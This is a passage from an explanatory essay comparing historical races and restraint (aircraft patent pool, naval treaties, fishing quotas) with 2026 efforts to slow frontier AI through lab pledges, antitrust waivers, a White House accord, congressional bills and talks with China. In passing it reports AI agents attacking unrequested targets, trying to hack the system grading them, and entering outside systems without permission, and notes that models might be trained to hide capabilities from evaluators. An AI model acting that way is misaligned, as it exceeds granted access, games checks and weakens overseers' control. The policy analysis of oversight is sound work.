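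The United States entered the First World War in April 1917 and needed thousands of aircraft. Under pressure from the government, the manufacturers formed an association in July and agreed to share their patents. Each manufacturer paid $200 per aircraft, most of which went to the holders of the Wright and Curtiss patents until each holder had received $2 million. Members could also use one another's later patents, usually without paying more, although a board could award extra payment for an exceptional invention.

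The association could check payments easily because the government was by far the largest buyer and knew how many aircraft each firm had delivered. Congress had also set aside money to take over the patents if necessary, which gave the government power over anyone who refused to join. Manufacturers then competed over designs and government contracts.

*The Myth of the Early Aviation Patent Hold-up* (Katznelson and Howells, 2015) disputes the usual account, in which the patents held back the industry until the pool removed the obstacle. It argues that the patents had not prevented anyone from building aircraft, and that the government used its position as the main buyer to get the technology cheaply. American manufacturers had little experience and few orders before the war, which could explain their slow start just as well as the patents could.

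Economists also disagree about how the pool affected later inventions. Suppose an improvement costs 10 to develop and saves each of five manufacturers 4, or 20 in total. If the manufacturer that develops it has to share it for free, that firm saves 4 but spends 10, a net loss of 6, so no firm will pay for the work. If it can charge each of the other four firms 3, it earns a profit of 6. But two firms may then spend 10 each trying to get the patent first, and their combined spending would equal the total savings.

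The US Justice Department sued over the first danger in 1972, arguing that the pool had reduced competition in research, and a court settlement dissolved the pool in 1975. American aviation had made enormous progress while the pool existed, but the armed forces had paid for much of the research, so the pool's record is little evidence of how firms would have behaved without such a customer. Gan modelled full publication among AI labs, which would work much like this pool.

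### Conditions that helped restraint to last

| Case | Rivals | Checking compliance | Enforcer | Outsiders | Where rivalry went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Five governments | Easy for the number of ships, hard for their weight | None | Countries outside the treaty | Large cruisers |
| Fishing | Dozens to hundreds of boats per fishery | Fairly easy in port, harder at sea | Government | Few, since the government can exclude them | Lower costs and better prices |
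| Cigarette advertising | Six main companies | Very easy | Government | Newcomers, at a disadvantage | Print, billboards and later discounts |
| High-speed trading | Six leading firms | Automatic on each exchange | The exchange | Dozens of other trading venues | Other venues |
| Aircraft patents | Most US manufacturers | Easy | The association, backed by the government | Foreign manufacturers | Designs and government contracts |

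Having few rivals seems to matter mainly when nobody can enforce the rule. Five governments could watch one another and respond to a violation, but hundreds of boat owners could not have kept a voluntary promise to stay in port. Even a large fleet slowed down when a government enforced the rule. High-speed trading has only a few leading firms, but that hasn't restrained the race, because no single exchange has authority over the whole market.

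The easiest rules to check limited things people could count or see, such as battleships, landed fish or television advertisements. But these were not always what mattered most. The naval powers could count ships more easily than they could weigh them. Similarly, in AI, outsiders can find a large data centre more easily than they can tell whether a lab is using it to serve customers or train a stronger model.

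How much rivalry shifts to other methods depends on how far a rule reduces what rivals can gain by competing. The battleship treaty and the advertising ban each removed one method of competing, and the rivals turned to the next best. Catch shares reduced what a boat could gain from its rivals by any method, so there was much less reason to fit bigger engines or fish in storms. A limit on training larger AI models would probably push labs towards improving their models in other ways, as the limit on battleships pushed navies towards cruisers, and whether that would be safer depends on the methods the labs chose.

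Most of these rules also protected firms or countries that were already strong. The naval ratios largely followed existing strength, fishing quotas went to established boats, and the advertising ban put new cigarette brands at a disadvantage. These advantages help explain why the strong accepted the rules. They also mean a common rule can raise profits without serving the public, so support from the leading companies is weak evidence that a rule is good for anyone else.

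These cases make restraint look easier than it is, because the selection includes only races that were at least partly restrained. In a report on the sablefish study, the broadcaster KQED noted that boats were still racing for swordfish, monkfish, herring and Dungeness crab in parts of the United States, although economists had recommended individual quotas for decades.

Attempts to limit navies had also failed before one succeeded. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, publicly proposed that Britain and Germany stop building battleships for a year. If Germany gave up the three it was expected to start, Britain would give up five. He repeated the proposal in 1913, but Germany never accepted it, and the two countries were still building when war broke out in 1914.

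The Anglo-German naval race had only two main rivals, and their battleships were as easy to count as those limited by the Washington treaty of 1922. But a pause in building would have preserved Britain's lead, which Germany was trying to reduce. In Washington, Japan accepted a smaller fleet for a time because it got safer home waters in return and could not afford to win the race. Cost alone therefore does not stop a race if the side that is behind still expects to gain by catching up.

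## Attempts in 2026 to slow or regulate the frontier AI race

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a pause, provided every rival joined. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

Over the rest of the year, labs, the White House and members of Congress proposed ways around that difficulty. A measure can weaken a race by reducing what the winner gains, making faster development more expensive, holding labs liable for harm they cause, or helping rivals verify each other's restraint. The measures of 2026 did the most to help verification and the least to reduce the winner's gains.

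### The September statements

In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models. On 12 September he asked the labs themselves to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet.

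He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their misbehaviour. He now argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay set out three steps. First, each lab would admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law hindered such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

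Leaders of three rival labs voiced support for the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). But their support was not a promise to carry out its proposals, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) helps distinguish the two.

| Lab | What it committed to | What it only endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admitting embedded evaluators, whatever its rivals did | Joint limits on the pace of progress |
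| OpenAI | Admitting embedded evaluators too | Pacing the frontier, and a federal framework of safety standards |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Nothing specific | Amodei's argument ("Dario is right", wrote Elon Musk) |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific | The direction of Amodei's plan, with the details still to settle |

None of the three leaders who agreed with Amodei said how much slower his own lab would go. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the statements would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture". Berkowitz suggested another motive, avoiding a harsher crackdown by Congress shortly before the midterm elections.

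Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They could help rivals verify each other's restraint, but only if every leading lab admitted them and let them tell the others what they found. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, though those supervisors have legal powers, while a lab that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave.

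*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. By then OpenAI had paused its most advanced training for eleven days, and at the end of the month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, but neither pause bound other companies.

Amodei also wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He had seemed more open to a pause at Davos, but there he was answering a question about one that every competitor would join.

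### Antitrust law and the request for a waiver

American labs may break the law if they agree with one another to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification, and these can include agreements to limit output. Analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that a pause might fall into that category because direct competitors would be agreeing on when to bring products to market.

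A detailed agreement to pause AI development could carry more antitrust risk than a vague one. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. These details would make the agreement easier to enforce, but they would also make it look more like a cartel agreement.

Labs might struggle to defend a pause even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Labs would have to make roughly the same argument, that competition itself is the danger.

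Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a lab can lawfully slow down alone and hope that others follow. Labs could also lawfully slow down together if Congress limited how fast all of them could develop AI. Cigarette companies faced a similar problem in 1969, when they asked for an antitrust exemption before they would agree to stop advertising on television.

In his essay, Amodei asked for something narrower, a waiver for certain conversations about safety. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

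On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). CBS News reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs want a court order against the alleged agreement and three times their damages.

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the labs knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. No court appears to have ruled on these arguments by early December.

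Public praise for an essay seems to be weak evidence of an agreement, though the weeks of joint work may help the plaintiffs more. The plaintiffs would also have to show what customers lost, which is difficult because the labs kept releasing new models during the autumn. Even a weak case can discourage labs from discussing pace with each other, since anything they say might become evidence.

Opponents of an exemption fear that it would shelter a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse" and proposes a different way to organise safety talks. Contest theory partly supports this suspicion. In the two-firm race described at the start, a limit on both firms' spending raised each firm's profit from 10 to 40 without making anyone safer. Labs could therefore want permission to slow down together even if AI posed no danger.

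Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race. A limit that froze everyone's position would preserve the company's lead.

In a post archived by The Code, an Anthropic representative wrote that the company tries to support rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. SB 53, a California law it supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would likewise hold back only the very best models and leave those catching up alone.

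Such a rule would make leading less valuable, because a rival six months behind could catch up if the leader had to wait six months before its next advance. But if three labs were tied for the lead, the rule would bind all three, and they might save money together much as a cartel would. The reply is therefore more convincing when one lab has a clear lead than when several are close.

Gan suggests treating agreements on research pace and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. US law already has a precedent in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts judge qualifying joint ventures and standards groups by the rule of reason instead of condemning them automatically. A similar narrow waiver could let labs compare safety tests while still competing on price. A waiver for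 agreements to delay model releases would be harder to draft, because delaying a product also limits output.

### The White House accord

The White House chose a voluntary arrangement instead. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document named after Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia.

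The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls again.
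4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that lawyers think these meetings could raise antitrust concerns. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, though its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

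Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race. Each lab can still decide how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and it still gains as much by arriving a month ahead of its rivals. A voluntary promise to go slower would not hold in this model either, because each lab would profit by breaking it.

The audits could still reduce danger by making labs put more effort into safety. Gan estimates the effect by imposing a larger safety share on all three labs in the model:

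| Computing power for safety | Computing power that racing labs then choose for research | Chance of catastrophe when they race | Chance under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Gan's other figures imply that a 25% safety share would have cut the risk to about 46% if the labs had not responded by racing faster. The labs also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. If they learn 25% more from that research each month, the risk falls from 75% to 66%, instead of the 63% it would reach at the old speed.

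This response is probably too strong. The labs in Gan's model ignore the revenue they earn from customers during the race, so with a 25% safety share they stop serving customers and use the computing power for research. A real lab with billions of dollars in quarterly sales would be unlikely to do that. The accord also doesn't require any particular safety share, so 53.6% is a hypothetical result, not a forecast of the accord's effect.

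The prediction about speed also depends on the assumption that safety work uses computing power but never delays development. A worrying discovery can stop a training run, as one did at OpenAI in September. If auditors make more such discoveries and boards act on them, the accord may occasionally slow individual labs, though the labs would have no less reason to hurry between delays.

The accord is defensible despite these limits. It asks all signatories for the same controls, so a lab that pays for audits is at less of a disadvantage than if it acted alone. The controls also address faults labs had recently found. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed test incidents of their own.

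Mark Zuckerberg of Meta emphasised public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. An outside auditor that the public trusts can strengthen that confidence. The accord could also serve as a first draft of binding rules, which the White House was then considering.

The accord mainly improves verification inside each company. It doesn't require labs to publish audit results, so a lab can't use them to check whether its competitors are being careful. A law that copied the four layers would make the audits compulsory, but Gan points out that it still wouldn't limit how fast each lab moves. Such a law also looks less likely than it did in September. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

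### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed going further than the White House. By 4 December they had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

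| Proposal | Distinctive feature | What it would mainly change |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Verification |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | The cost of speed |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside labs, liability for harm and possible limits on capability growth | Verification, liability and speed itself |

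If labs needed approval before release, careful testing could save them time. Suppose a lab can skip tests that take 30 days, but doing so raises its chance of rejection by 50 percentage points, and a rejection delays release by 90 days. Skipping the tests would save 30 days but add an average of 45 days of delay from rejection. Without a regulator, the lab would release 30 days sooner by skipping them.

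This approach is limited because a model can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI's model broke into outside systems during internal tests, and a lab can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. A rule on releases would therefore do little about AI that speeds up its own development unless the regulator could also intervene during training.

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan uses, considered a stricter system in which outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company and the government would cap that risk. The group thought this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. That is a larger reduction than Gan found for a 25% safety share, but it is an opinion about a hypothetical system.

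The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would probably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. A lab would then bear a cost that currently falls on its victims, and could choose whether to avoid it by slowing down or by improving its safeguards.

Liability works less well against the worst disasters because a lab cannot pay more than it has. Suppose rushing a model adds a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $10 billion. A lab with only $100 billion would expect to pay $1 billion, so it would still gain by rushing if that earned it $2 billion. Collateral posted in advance, as Tan proposes, could close some of the gap between the expected harm and what the lab expects to pay.

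Limits on capability growth are the closest of these measures to the common rule in Gan's model, because only they address speed directly and they would bind every lab the regulator could reach. Amodei's outline for legislation also includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

A regulator would first have to decide what counts as growth. It could limit the computing power that labs use for research, but they might still make rapid progress with better methods. A limit based on test scores would also cover progress from better methods, but labs might hide what their models could do or train them to stay below the threshold. Government evaluators inside the labs would make either kind of limit easier to enforce, which is a good reason to put the evaluators and a limit in the same bill.

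Timing is another problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is the length of the whole takeoff period in Gan's baseline. If takeoff had already begun when Congress passed the law, the race could be over before the measures took effect. The draft also has only one Republican backer, and a president who opposes robust regulation could veto it.

### Rivalry with China

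The most common objection to American rules is that Chinese labs would not have to follow them. Sacks and others argued in September that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that if American labs slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead and create a serious security risk.

That lead, which Epoch AI put at seven months on average, may not provide much extra time. If American labs went at half speed while Chinese labs carried on as before, they would lose the lead in 14 months. At 80% of full speed, it would last 35 months. In both cases, the slowdown would have delayed American labs by a total of seven months by the time Chinese labs caught up, so a gentler slowdown would only spread the same delay over a longer period.

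By this reasoning, the objection is much stronger against limits on speed than against audits or liability. If safety checks slowed American labs by only 5%, a seven-month lead would last almost 12 years. Few of the measures that labs or governments adopted in 2026 are likely to have slowed development by more than 5%.

The calculation also assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese labs rely partly on copying American models, slower American progress gives them less to copy, and the American lead shrinks more slowly. But giving up even a short lead is riskier if AI helps to build its successors.

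Amodei wants to combine pacing with export controls on advanced chips. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid helping China close it. If the controls lengthened the lead, American labs could slow down for longer. But the controls might also make Chinese leaders less willing to trust an American offer to slow down together.

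The alternative is an agreement that includes China. Fudenberg and Koh note that their model of two firms facing a shared disaster may also apply to the United States and China, in which case distrust or news that arrives slowly could keep both countries racing.

Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, ABC News reported. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. Amodei thinks each side would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War treaties capped missiles but preserved deterrence.

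The comparison with nuclear arms control understates how hard an AI speed limit would be to verify. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show what a lab uses a data centre for. A country that secretly broke the limit might also gain more than one that built a few extra missiles, because its models could help it extend its lead. A speed limit would therefore need inspectors or some technical way to monitor chips, whereas a ban on helping people make biological weapons could do some good even with weak checks.

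Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. In November, however, the Communist Party's theory journal published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, Qiushi, November 2026). The essay weakens the claim that only Americans are worried, though it doesn't commit the Chinese government to slowing down.

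The White House also moved in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not change the prize or the speed of the race, but it could help each side learn sooner if the other lost control of a model.
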